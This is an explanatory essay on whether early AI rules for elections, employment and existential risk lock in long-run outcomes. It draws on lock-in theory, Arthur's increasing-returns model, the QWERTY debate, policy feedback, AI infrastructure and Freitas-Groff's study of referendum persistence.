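# The long-run consequences of early AI rules for elections, employment and existential risk

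## What does it mean for an AI rule to have long-run consequences?

A rule has long-run consequences when the world many years later differs from the world people would have had without it. Some writers hold that the rules governments and companies are making for artificial intelligence (AI) in the 2020s will shape politics, work and perhaps human survival for decades or longer, because so many other institutions are coming to depend on AI. Others reply that legislatures revise rules all the time, that early rules are often wrong, and that talk of irreversible choices mostly helps people who want to hurry. The two sides often have different rules and very different lengths of time in mind.

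In elections, California's AB 2355 requires political committees to add the disclaimer "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. Minnesota goes further and forbids unauthorised deepfakes (realistic fabricated video, images or audio) of candidates when the aim is to injure the candidate or influence the vote. In employment, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on September 30, 2026. From July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, and those who rely on one "primarily" must have a human corroborate the decision, according to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act'*.

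The remaining area is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A rule in this area might require developers to test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, for dangerous capabilities before release. California's SB 53 is a partial version of such a rule. It requires developers of the largest models to adopt safety policies and safeguards against dangerous capabilities, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others*.

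These are all statutes, but "rule" here also covers court decisions about what a statute means or whom the state may enforce it against. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a federal judge barred Montana from applying its law on AI campaign advertising to a former legislator and a political action committee during that year's election. The text of the law did not change. Courts may also have to settle what SB 947 means, because it does not define "primarily relies", and National Law Review expects litigation over the gap.

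Technical standards, treaties and promises by companies also count. A specification for marking synthetic images may have no legal force but still determine what a later labelling law can realistically require. Treaties commit governments that have not yet taken office. An example of a company promise is the voluntary accord to "self-police" AI development that leading technology executives signed in September 2026, according to President Trump in CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*.

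### Path dependence and lock-in

Path dependence means that later outcomes depend on which of several possible choices people made earlier. Much of politics meets this weak condition to some degree. Lock-in is the strong version, in which the range of outcomes that remain likely undergoes a large and lasting reduction.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the most careful definition of lock-in. A feature of humanity's long-term future becomes locked in at a given moment if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain beforehand and significantly less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer possibilities keeping a non-trivial probability. The paper defines the probability that an institution will last as the forecast of a hyper-informed observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations and treats only effectively unpredictable things, like the weather, as random.

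Suppose that before a legislature votes, such an observer gives each of four possible regimes for automated dismissal in 2060 a 25% chance. If the vote raises one regime's chance to 35%, the outcome is path-dependent. If it raises one to 94% and leaves the others at 2% each, most people would call it lock-in. There is no exact percentage in between at which path dependence becomes lock-in. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill accepts this and treats lock-in as a large amount of predictable path dependence.

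Defining lock-in by the probability of change avoids a problem with the more literal definition, which asks whether change is possible. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) uses the literal one, describing key aspects of the future as becoming almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman object that this definition depends on who is supposed to be able to make the change. MacAskill gives an example that shows the difficulty. Rulers who shape a society to their liking and keep it that way forever could change their minds on any given day, but they never do.

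A legislature can repeal an ordinary statute whenever it has the votes, so on the literal reading hardly any statute could count as lock-in. On the probabilistic reading, a statute counts if the votes for repeal are very unlikely to materialise. Proponents of the probabilistic definition concede that it does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze somebody's current best guess from the settled view of a society that has thought hard and remains open to argument.

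MacAskill prefers to talk about "persistent path-dependence", meaning an effect that could easily have failed to occur, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes the expected value of the future. Expected value is the average of how good each possible future would be, weighted by its probability. He thinks an effect must meet all three conditions to answer the objection that the effects of our actions "wash out" over long enough periods, so that nothing short of extinction makes a foreseeable difference.

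Few AI statutes could meet the condition on duration as MacAskill states it, but we can relax it to decades without damaging the rest of his account. The condition on predictability is harder to relax. Suppose California's advertising label survives for a century, and campaigns in 2126 look different because of it. Unless somebody today can say whether the difference is likely to be an improvement, the label's durability gives a legislator no reason to vote for or against it. Showing that an early rule will last therefore helps us decide what the rule should be only if we can also say whether its effects are likely to be good or bad.

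### Years, decades, indefinitely

"Long-run" can mean several years, several decades, or as long as civilisation lasts. People in this debate switch between these meanings, and the evidence for each timespan is quite different.

We can observe a rule's consequences over a few years. The Montana order concerns a single election, and by 2030 there will be several years of experience with SB 947. Over decades, the best available guide is how long earlier laws survived and what became of the industries and habits that grew up around them, though the analogy with AI may be poor. For consequences that last indefinitely, there is no track record. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that institutions built on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at least as well as people, could pursue a fixed set of values for at least millions and plausibly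 trillions of years. Their claim is mostly about feasibility, and they say much less about how likely this is.

Someone could consistently think that a labelling law will matter in 2028, doubt that it will matter in 2050, and still worry about permanent rule by a machine-enforced constitution. The survival of a nineteenth-century statute into the present is evidence that laws can last for many decades, but it does very little to support the claim that a law will last forever.

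MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which short-term control extends into long-term control. For example, a world government that can very probably hold power for 10 years could use those years to secure the next 20, use the 20 to secure 40, and so on. More speculatively, he suggests that the American founders may have started such a process, since the liberal values in their constitution have lasted over 250 years in modified but recognisable form and could still shape whatever order follows AGI.

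This argument, however, depends on the government surviving every period. If its probability of surviving each one were 0.9, it would have a probability of about 0.59 of surviving the first five periods (310 years) and about 0.12 of surviving twenty. To have a decent chance of lasting indefinitely, its probability of surviving each period would have to rise quickly towards 1. We cannot determine from the history of legislation whether advanced AI could bring that about.

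### A rule and its effects

The persistence of a rule also differs from the persistence of its effects. A rule's persistence is the extra time it is in force because someone adopted it, which can be much shorter than the age of the statute. If California would have passed SB 947 in 2028 anyway, then passing it in 2026 added two years of human review, even if the Act stays in force for fifty. The persistence of an effect is how long the consequences last, which may be longer or shorter than the life of the rule.

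A short-lived measure can have lasting effects. Langdon Winner, a political theorist, gives an example in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), drawing on the historian Robert Ozanne. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed pneumatic moulding machines at his reaper factory in Chicago, at an estimated cost of $500,000. He was fighting the iron moulders' union, and the machines let him replace its skilled members with unskilled labour. They made worse castings at higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years, but by then the union was gone. This was a factory owner's decision rather than a law, but a temporary statute could work in the same way if it lasted long enough to break up an organisation that nobody afterwards rebuilt.

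A rule can also last a long time and have little effect. The Logan Act, a US statute of 1799 that forbids unauthorised private citizens to negotiate with foreign governments in disputes with the United States, is still in force, but prosecutors have never won a conviction under it. It may have deterred a few people, but its two centuries in force are a poor measure of its effect.

AI labelling laws could go the same way if campaigns ignore them or if most advertising falls outside them. Jones Walker's *You Believe What You See, And This Election Is Built Around It* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted 220 advertisements made at least partly with AI in the 2026 midterm campaign and found a disclaimer on only 27% of them. Some states require no label, so the figure doesn't measure how often campaigns break the law, but it does suggest how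 much campaign material can go unlabelled while other states have labelling laws in force.

### Early freedom and late knowledge

The classic reason to expect *early* rules to matter more than later ones comes from Winner, who wrote that people have the most choice the very first time they introduce a technology. After that, choices become fixed in equipment, investment and habit, and "the original flexibility vanishes for all practical purposes once the initial commitments are made". He compared technical innovations to legislative acts and political foundings, which set a framework for public life over many generations.

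Winner's best-known example is a set of some two hundred low overpasses on Long Island. Citing Robert Caro's biography of the planner Robert Moses, Winner reported that Moses had them built low, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, to keep twelve-foot buses, and the poor and black New Yorkers who rode them, off his parkways. Scholars have since disputed parts of this story. If it is right, a construction specification excluded people as a discriminatory law would, and continued to do so long after Moses's political alliances had fallen apart.

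Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, quotes Winner's claim to explain why she studied six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one people testified over about 15 hours. They came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, which matters if latitude is greatest at the start.

"Vanishes" is too strong if taken literally. Winner supports the claim with well-chosen cases but no measurements, and some of them count against it. He describes how the disability movement of the 1970s drew attention to buses, buildings and pavements that shut people out, after which designers began to rebuild a range of them. He also notes that important design choices remain open after the decision to adopt a technology. Change in these cases was expensive and came late, but it was possible.

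David Collingridge, writing in the same year as Winner, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easy to control in its early stages, but that too little is known then about its harmful consequences to warrant controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). This problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, complicates the case for making rules as soon as possible, which Winner's claim by itself would suggest. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. Decades later everyone could see the pollution, but other technologies had come to depend on the car and would have had to change with it.

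Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can correct cheaply and keeping options open. In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), the philosopher Marvin Croy doubts that this follows. He points out that keeping decisions correctable costs money, and that someone who could not foresee air pollution in 1908 could not have worked out how much to spend on monitoring it. He also thinks the dilemma exaggerates how little we know about a technology early on and how little we can do about it later. Forecasts about the electric car in 1990 were surely much better than forecasts about the petrol car in 1908, because people had already lived with cars.

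This second criticism seems right, and it applies more to some AI rules than to others. Legislators can draw on long experience of misleading political advertising when they regulate synthetic campaign videos, but they have much less experience to draw on when they write rules against catastrophic harm from future models.

The dilemma also applies to the rules themselves. A new law has side effects that its drafters cannot foresee, and by the time these become clear, firms have hired compliance staff, courts have built up precedents, and some people have come to rely on the law's protection. Early rules may therefore preserve control over a technology but become hard to change themselves. Whether to act, wait or legislate provisionally is a further question.

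### Rules that nobody makes

A government's decision not to make a rule for AI can also have long-run consequences, because older law and private decisions fill the gap, and people build on those as readily as they build on a statute. Shapanka, in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, observes that without federal rules on AI in elections, campaigns and developers have to cope with "outdated rules written for other problems". The lack of a rule can also persist more easily than a statute, because it has no text for critics to attack, no expiry date, and nobody has to vote to renew it.

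Sometimes a rule is absent only briefly. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed an earlier No Robo Bosses Act, SB 7, calling its restrictions overly broad. Elletson (2025) reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* that he also wanted to see first how forthcoming state privacy regulations would work. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, promised a new proposal in 2026 that would meet the governor's objections, and Newsom signed it within a year.

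The veto left California without a statute of this kind only briefly, but it may affect the content of the law for much longer. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the vetoed bill would have covered independent contractors and virtually all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion. SB 947 deals mainly with discipline and dismissal, so a job applicant rejected by an algorithm must look elsewhere for help.

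## Does AI infrastructure make early rules harder to change?

People who think today's AI rules will bind us for decades usually have infrastructure in mind. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, write that today's institutions and regulations "will shape AI trajectories for decades", but they don't argue for it. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that a course set by market dominance, infrastructure or institutional routine becomes difficult or impossible to reverse, so the timing of regulation matters as much as its content.

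The argument that early AI rules will be hard to change rests on the claims that AI is becoming infrastructure, that infrastructure is hard to replace once people depend on it, and that early rules become part of the infrastructure. The third claim is the weak one, because many rules about infrastructure never become part of it. Getting every driver in a country to use the other side of the road would take an enormous effort, but governments can change the speed limit on the same roads by putting up new signs.

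### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the standard account of how an early accident can have permanent effects in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He considers people choosing between technologies that have increasing returns, which means that each technology improves as more people adopt it and so becomes more attractive to the next adopter.

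Puffert's *Path Dependence* describes a simple model in which people choose one at a time between two technologies, A and B. Before anyone has adopted either, half of them value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each person who adopts a technology adds 0.1 to its value for everyone.

At first people follow their own tastes. But suppose more fans of B than of A happen to arrive early, so that B has 60 adopters and A has 39. To the next fan of A, B is now worth 8 + 6 = 14 and A only 10 + 3.9 = 13.9, so they choose B too. Once B leads by more than 20, everyone who arrives chooses B, and its lead can only grow. The same would happen with A if it led by more than 20.

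Each new arrival is equally likely to be of either type, so the lead moves up and down at random until one technology is 21 ahead. This is certain to happen eventually, and it takes 441 arrivals on average (21 squared). An observer who knew everybody's tastes could predict that one technology will take the whole market, but would have only a 50% chance of guessing which one. If the fans of B valued A at 9 rather than 8, A would need a lead of only 11 to win them over, and it would take the market about 66% of the time.

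In another version, the market settles on the worse option. Everyone initially values A at 10 and B at 4, but each person who adopts A raises its value by 0.1, while each person who adopted B would raise its value by 0.3. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after. Once 90 people have adopted A, it is worth 19 to the next person, but B would have been worth 31 if they had all chosen it instead.

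These results require increasing returns. Arthur's earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), compares increasing returns with diminishing returns, where an option gets worse as more people adopt it. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as builders use up the good dam sites. Under diminishing returns, people move towards the less popular option, so the two share the market and early accidents average out.

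The model also shows why early intervention can be much cheaper than late intervention. In the version with two types of people, if a government orders ten units of A before anyone else arrives, A's chance of taking the market rises from 50% to about 74%. If the government places the same order when B already leads by 50, B still leads by 40 and the outcome doesn't change. To attract even the people who naturally prefer A, a subsidy to A would have to exceed 3 when B leads by 50, and 8 when B leads by 100. Arthur concludes that small subsidies won't bring back an excluded technology, but large ones may drive out the dominant one.

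To keep the model simple, Arthur assumes that nobody can wait to see which technology wins, that nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices, and that the benefits of further adoption never run out. The last assumption is doubtful for much of AI, because a service's millionth customer probably improves it less than its thousandth did. Arthur notes that if returns level off, both technologies can survive.

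### QWERTY and its critics

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous example of this process. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop the typebars from jamming. Remington's mechanics largely finished the layout in 1873. Its lead was small, and there can't have been many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Rival designs soon eliminated typebars, and some had a more sensible keyboard, with ten letters in the home row that could spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these machines began to offer QWERTY as an option.

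David attributes the persistence of Remington's keyboard to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and was designed for that keyboard from the start. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and typists learned the layout they expected offices to have. David identifies three conditions that made this possible. The keyboard had to match the layout the typist had memorized, the whole system got cheaper as more people used it, and typists could not easily recover what they had invested in their skills.

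By the 1890s, however, altering a keyboard cost much less than retraining a typist, so manufacturers adapted to typists. People tend to change the parts of a system that are easy to alter to fit the parts that are hard to alter.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to the Dvorak keyboard, its best-known rival. David had cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on Dvorak paid for itself within ten days. Puffert writes that Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the dramatic claims for Dvorak came from dubious experiments, and that they cited ergonomic studies putting its advantage at no more than 2 to 6%. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further, arguing that QWERTY and its foreign variants, such as AZERTY, were highly efficient adaptations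 to their users' needs.

Puffert accepts that switching keyboards now would not be worthwhile. But a good layout can still have succeeded by accident, and he points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's claim about who taught typing and on which machines.

The critics then generalized the objection. Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* distinguishes three degrees of path dependence. Its example is the contest between video formats, but a rule can illustrate them too, such as a legislature's choice between two formats for marking AI-generated images.

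- In the first degree, the formats are equally good, and the chosen one lasts for fifty years at nobody's expense.
- In the second degree, the chosen format turns out to be worse, but nobody could have known this at the time. People regret the choice, but it wasn't a mistake given what they knew.
- In the third degree, a better choice was available and people could have known it, or a change today would be worth its cost and still doesn't happen.

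Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that third-degree cases are common, because anyone who can see a better arrangement has a reason to bring it about. For example, in the version of Arthur's model where everyone ends up with the worse technology, the owner of the better one could sell it below cost to early customers and recover the loss later.

This argument is a good reply to people who think markets are full of avoidable mistakes, but it is much less reassuring about early AI rules. A legislature that regulates a technology before anyone understands its effects is likely to produce path dependence of the second degree, which Liebowitz and Margolis regard as commonplace. Showing that a rule will last also doesn't require showing that it is inefficient. Puffert adds that path dependence can decide who wins and who loses even when total efficiency is not at stake, which the three degrees do not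 account for. Political disputes are often mainly about who wins and who loses.

Their objection does give us a useful test. We should expect an arrangement that people know is bad to last only if those who could change it would lose more than they gained by doing so, counting the effort of getting everyone to agree.

### From markets to politics

Governments can solve some problems that markets can't. On 3 September 1967, Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right, a change no driver could have made alone. Bad rules might therefore be easier to change than bad keyboard layouts.

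The political scientist Paul Pierson argues in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics* (2000) that particular courses of action can be almost impossible to reverse once introduced. Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson’s Path Dependence)* (2008) lists the four features of politics that he thinks make it prone to this: it depends on collective action, it is dense with institutions, people in authority can use their position to gain more power, and it is complex and opaque.

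An agency that audits hiring software has to recruit engineers, write guidance and build a reporting system. Once it has paid these set-up costs, keeping its scheme is cheaper than starting again with a different one, even if the other scheme would have been the better choice at the outset.

The need to coordinate also makes early rules harder to change. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the ‘Carriers of History’?*, extends his account of keyboards to institutions. Shared experience gives people consistent expectations of one another, which lets them coordinate without anyone in charge. He also compares an organisation's information channels and codes to durable capital equipment. For example, employers, software vendors, insurers and courts all need to know what counts as an "automated decision", and an employer that adopts a better definition before the others do gains little.

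A policy can also create groups, habits or institutions that later defend or attack it, a process called policy feedback. The economist Douglass North observed that if institutions reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates. Similarly, if a rule rewards well-documented risk assessments, people will become good at documenting them, and some will depend on the rule for their living. Paz thinks that risk-based AI regulation already leads firms to design their systems around the legal categories rather than around safety. He gives no data for this, but we would expect it from North's observation.

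Many actors can also block a change. If five bodies must all agree to a repeal, and each agrees with an independent probability of 0.7, the repeal succeeds only about 17% of the time. In practice the probabilities are not independent, since one party may control several of the bodies, which makes repeal more likely than this in some years and almost impossible in others. A new law faces the same obstacles, which is one more reason the absence of a rule can last.

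Feedback can also work against a policy. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises recent accounts of gradual human disempowerment by AI because they include only the feedback that makes matters worse, as though nobody would organise to stop a slide towards catastrophe. A careless reading of Pierson is open to the same criticism. A rule that visibly burdens many people creates opponents, who may be better organised than its supporters.

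British coal wagons show how technical and political persistence can combine. In the mid-nineteenth century it suited both collieries and railways for the collieries to own their own small wagons, and the government gave wagon owners certain rights to protect them from the railways. By the early twentieth century the railways had to carry even antiquated wagons at set rates or pay the owners heavy compensation.

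Puffert reports estimates by the historian Scott that large modern wagons under railway control would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and earned a return to society of about 24%. But the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone, and the compensation rule made removing them expensive. The small wagons lasted until the government nationalised both industries after the Second World War. Another historian, Van Vleck, defends the small wagons as a crude form of just-in-time delivery, though Scott found that few coal users benefited from small deliveries.

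A rule about who owed what to whom did much to keep the wagons in use, although they also had to fit the terminals, tracks and sidings around them. Once the government changed that rule, a remedy quickly followed. This should make us cautious about claims that AI infrastructure will hold early rules in place, because the rules may instead hold the infrastructure in place.

### Which parts of AI are infrastructure?

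Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, draws on earlier studies of infrastructure to say that a technology becomes infrastructural when others organise their practices around it, need access to it to participate, and cannot replace it without serious disruption. The article is conceptual and does not test these conditions on data. Still, the conditions are clear enough to show that "AI infrastructure" has different parts, and that a rule can get built into some of them much more firmly than into others.

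Frontier developers depend on very specialised chips, and nobody can add circuits to a chip after it leaves the factory. A rule that every AI chip must be able to report its location would therefore be much harder to apply once manufacturers had produced several million chips without that ability. This difficulty would last only until those chips were replaced, and Puffert calls persistence that rests only on durable equipment the most trivial kind for that reason. The software that programmers have written for one manufacturer's chips may last much longer, because each new generation of chips has to run it, just as new typewriters had to suit typists who had already learned the QWERTY layout.

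The timing of rules for data centres matters because so much construction is happening at once. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that worldwide demand will rise from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 in 2030, with AI accounting for around 70% of capacity. If this is roughly right, about two-thirds to three-quarters of the capacity in 2030 will have been added since 2023. Schön and colleagues want environmental assessments to be compulsory before any major expansion. Such a rule is relatively cheap to follow before construction and may be very expensive to follow afterwards. Operators who built under a more permissive rule will also ask for an exemption from the stricter one, and will often have a fair case.

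Many organisations rent computers from cloud providers. To switch providers, a customer may have to move its data, rewrite software that relies on the old provider's services and repeat its security checks. Rules get built into these arrangements through contracts, which settle where data may be kept, who may inspect it and who pays when something goes wrong. Customers then design their own procedures around those terms. Governments can make switching easier. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, obliges cloud providers to help customers move to a competitor.

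A developer can sometimes replace one AI model with another by editing a few lines of code. It is harder to replace what a customer has built around the model, such as its instructions, its tests and its employees' sense of when not to trust the output. Compliance can also make switching harder. If a hospital has to validate a diagnostic system from scratch whenever it changes supplier, the validation rule gives it a reason to stay with the current one. The rule may still be worth having, but it discourages competition.

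Arthur's model best fits standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user by operating other software. Agents need shared conventions for identifying themselves and for connecting to tools. The Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2024, connects models to tools and data. A convention becomes more useful to developers as more services accept it, and services have more reason to accept it as more developers use it. Suppose a law requires agents to identify the company that runs them, and engineers add a field for the company's name to the common standard. If legislators later decide they need the individual user's name instead, they will have to get thousands of services to change at the same time.

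Public procurement matters because governments can be large early customers. Puffert gives the example of the light-water nuclear reactor, which began as a power plant for submarines. Its backers rushed it into civilian use during the Cold War to show that nuclear technology had peaceful uses. Engineers then had more experience with this design than with any other, so it was the rational choice for the next reactor. The economist Robin Cowan thinks other designs might have been better if they had received as much development. Similarly, a government that writes one supplier's audit format into the contracts of ten departments may make that format the standard without meaning to.

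The argument is stronger for countries that buy their AI from abroad. Herrera observes that such countries may adopt AI widely without controlling its financial or technical foundations. Kenya's parliament, for example, can't amend a convention in the software that Kenyan ministries import as it can amend Kenyan law. Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements by African governments and the African Union, together with national AI strategies, and found little discussion of concentrated power or technological dependence. If they are right, some of the rules these governments will find hardest to change are ones they had no part in making.

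### Can infrastructure be so fluid?

One objection is that AI still appears to be changing quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes in the capability lead between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median tenure of about seven weeks. It also estimates that open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for others to run, lag the frontier by about four months. Prices for a given level of performance have also been falling.

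These are good reasons to doubt that any particular model is irreplaceable. In Arthur's model the basic value of each technology stays the same, but a real competitor can improve. Suppose B leads by 50, so B is worth 3 more than A even to people who prefer A. If a new version of A is worth 4 more than the old one, they will choose A. With a new leader every couple of months, a rival's improvement may often outweigh the convenience of not switching.

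But Epoch's count measures what models can do, not which models people use or how hard it would be for them to switch. A bank might reasonably keep a model that has fallen to fifth place if it does the job and has passed the bank's checks.

The lead can also change 17 times while staying within a small group of companies. Schön and colleagues cite research that the cost of training frontier models has grown about 2.4-fold per year since 2016, and would exceed $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. Few organisations can afford that. Jedlička writes that seven large technology companies and a handful of others control leading AI research. A regulator therefore has only a few firms to deal with at the frontier, but this alone does not show that their customers are locked in.

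Early rules could be hard to change even if AI models change quickly, because things that change quickly often depend on something that hardly changes. None of the original railway equipment of the early nineteenth century is still in use, but the gauge that George Stephenson took from a coal tramway near Newcastle is now standard on over half of the world's railway routes. Engineers could replace locomotives many times because each new one fitted the old track. Typewriter makers in the 1890s ended up with the same keyboard precisely because they could change their keyboards cheaply.

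A company that can swap one AI model for another in an afternoon can probably do so because both models accept requests in the same format and connect to the same tools. The easier it is to change models, the more people will come to rely on these shared conventions. Falling prices also make it easier to try a competitor, but they bring in more users, all of whom would have to adapt if the conventions changed.

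The turnover that Epoch reports is evidence that models, and perhaps the companies that make them, are not locked in, but it is very weak evidence about standards, contracts and data centres. It also suggests how a rule could remain in force after it has stopped having much effect, since a law that applies only to the companies that lead in 2026 will do little once others can match their capabilities.

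Shared conventions are not permanent either. Six railway gauges were in widespread use in North America by the 1870s, but the continent standardised quickly once people wanted to send goods over long distances and the railways began to cooperate. Spain still has its own gauge because converting it would cost an estimated $5 billion. Puffert thinks differences persisted where railways had laid a lot of track before the value of a common gauge became clear. If the same is true of AI, a convention's age matters less than how much people build on it before they discover its faults.

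### Driving sides and speed limits

The argument that infrastructure makes early rules harder to change applies to rules that people can follow only by matching one another, and to rules that attach valuable rights to long-lived assets. For example, the side of the road is much harder to change than the speed limit because a driver can slow down whatever others do, but needs everyone else to switch sides at the same time. The argument does not apply to rules that each person or company can follow alone and at little cost.

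A legal format for marking synthetic images is like a rule about which side of the road to drive on. Cameras, editing software and websites all have to recognise the same mark, and nobody benefits from using a better one that the others can't read. The identification standard for agents is similar. Permits and compensation rights for data centres are more like the coal wagons, because a government can change them but will have to face opposition from the owners or compensate them.

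California's disclaimer rule for political advertisements is much more like a speed limit. If the legislature changes the wording, a campaign can use the new words in its next advertisement without waiting for other campaigns. The same goes for numerical thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Changing that number would affect which companies have duties, and companies would lobby over it, but no network of machines would stop working. The laboratories and testing methods that grow up around such a rule may be much harder to replace than the number.

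The "No Robo Bosses Act" falls somewhere in between. Employers will train managers to review dismissals, and vendors will probably add a review step to their software. But if California redefines what it means to rely "primarily" on an automated system, each employer can adjust separately. If the Act proves hard to repeal, it will more likely be because of policy feedback, in which workers come to expect a human decision and their unions defend it. This can happen whether or not AI is infrastructure.

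Even where investment makes a rule harder to change, it usually hinders tightening the rule more than loosening it. An employer that has built a review step can drop it at almost no cost if the law becomes more permissive, but one that has automated its dismissals and let its personnel staff go will have to hire again if the law becomes stricter. Similarly, a data centre built without regard to its power supply will need changes to comply with a stricter law. In such cases, infrastructure better explains why an early lack of rules would last than why an early strict rule would.

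An exception arises when strict rules protect the companies that already comply with them. A large developer that has paid for a compliance department may be glad that every newcomer must pay for one too. It may then defend a rule it originally opposed, whether or not the rule makes anyone safer.

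## How long do laws last once they are passed?

Measuring a rule's persistence, rather than its age, requires knowing what would have happened if the vote had gone the other way.

In 2023, while finishing his doctorate at Stanford, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff traced the history of more than 800 state policies that American voters had narrowly approved or rejected in referendums since 1900. According to his abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, passing a referendum makes the policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later. He describes this as the first systematic evidence of how persistent policy choices are.

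### Narrow winners and narrow losers

Comparing all the policies that passed with all those that failed would exaggerate the effect of passing. A policy that wins 70% of the vote is more popular than one that wins 30%, and it will probably still be more popular in twenty years. So we would expect it to be in force more often even if the vote had no lasting effect.

Freitas-Groff therefore looked only at referendums that ended within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, which is usually 50%. A measure that gets 50.3% has almost the same support as one that gets 49.7%, and rain in one county could account for the difference, but only the first becomes law. If policies that narrowly passed are in force much more often decades later than policies that narrowly failed, the most likely reason is the vote. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, because they fit a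 curve (a regression) to the outcomes on each side of the threshold and measure the jump (the discontinuity) between the two curves there.

After 100 years, just under 80% of the proposals that narrowly passed were in force. Just under 40% of those that narrowly failed were also in force, because people had revived and passed them later. So of every 100 proposals that narrowly passed, about 40 would probably have been in force a century later even if they had failed, and the vote made a lasting difference to about 40 others. The gap between the two groups shrinks mostly in the first few years or decades, and very slowly after that.

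Freitas-Groff scored each policy's impact on a five-point scale and collected official forecasts of its cost. Neither measure predicted how persistent a policy would be, which suggests that the survivors are not just trivial laws that nobody bothers to repeal. The effect got larger when he dropped policies that had arguably become obsolete, because legislatures often repeal such laws. The results were also very similar across subjects and the political spectrum.

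Most AI rules come from legislatures, so it matters whether the result holds outside referendums. Some states give voters' decisions special protection. According to When the People Decide, a podcast on ballot initiatives, California's legislature passed a "three strikes" sentencing law in 1994, months before voters were due to decide on the same proposal. The campaigner Mike Reynolds continued with the ballot measure because a proposition passed by voters is much harder to amend or repeal. An ordinary AI statute such as SB 947 doesn't have this protection.

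Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in acts of Congress, state legislation and referendums abroad, though these samples are much smaller and don't run as long. He also used a simulation to estimate what happens when a vote isn't close. In it, policies with more than 55% support were about a quarter less persistent at 100 years, because a policy that popular would often have passed eventually anyway.

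### Forty extra years or a hundred?

We can turn these percentages into years by adding up the gap over time. While the gap is 40 points, passing a policy adds an average of 0.4 years in force for each calendar year. If the gap stayed at 40 points for a century, passing the policy would add an average of 40 years in force.

This is a little low, because the gap starts at 100 points, when every winning proposal is law and no losing one is. Freitas-Groff puts the half-life at about 50 years. If that means the gap was 50 points at year 50, and it then fell to 40 points by year 100, the total for the century is roughly 50 to 60 extra years as law.

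But he thinks the true average is probably at least 100 years. About half of that average has to come from years after the first hundred, for which there is no data. His records start in 1900, so when he wrote in 2023, only policies that voters had decided on before about 1923 were a century old.

He goes beyond the data because the gap shrinks more slowly as time passes. If it had kept halving every 50 years, it would have been 25 points after a century instead of 40. If the second century repeated the first, 40% of those 40 points, or 16 points, would be left at year 200. He expects significantly more than that. The table takes 55 years as the total for the first century and shows how the answer depends on what happens afterward.

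| Yearly shrinkage of the gap after year 100 | Extra years in force after year 100 | Total extra years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 75 |
| 1% | 40 | 95 |
| 0.5% | 80 | 135 |

A total of 100 requires the gap to shrink by less than about 0.9% a year. In the figures above, it shrank by about 0.45% a year between years 50 and 100, so his estimate is a reasonable extrapolation. But it assumes that American states in the 2100s will revisit old laws about as rarely as they did in the late twentieth century, and nobody has any evidence about that.

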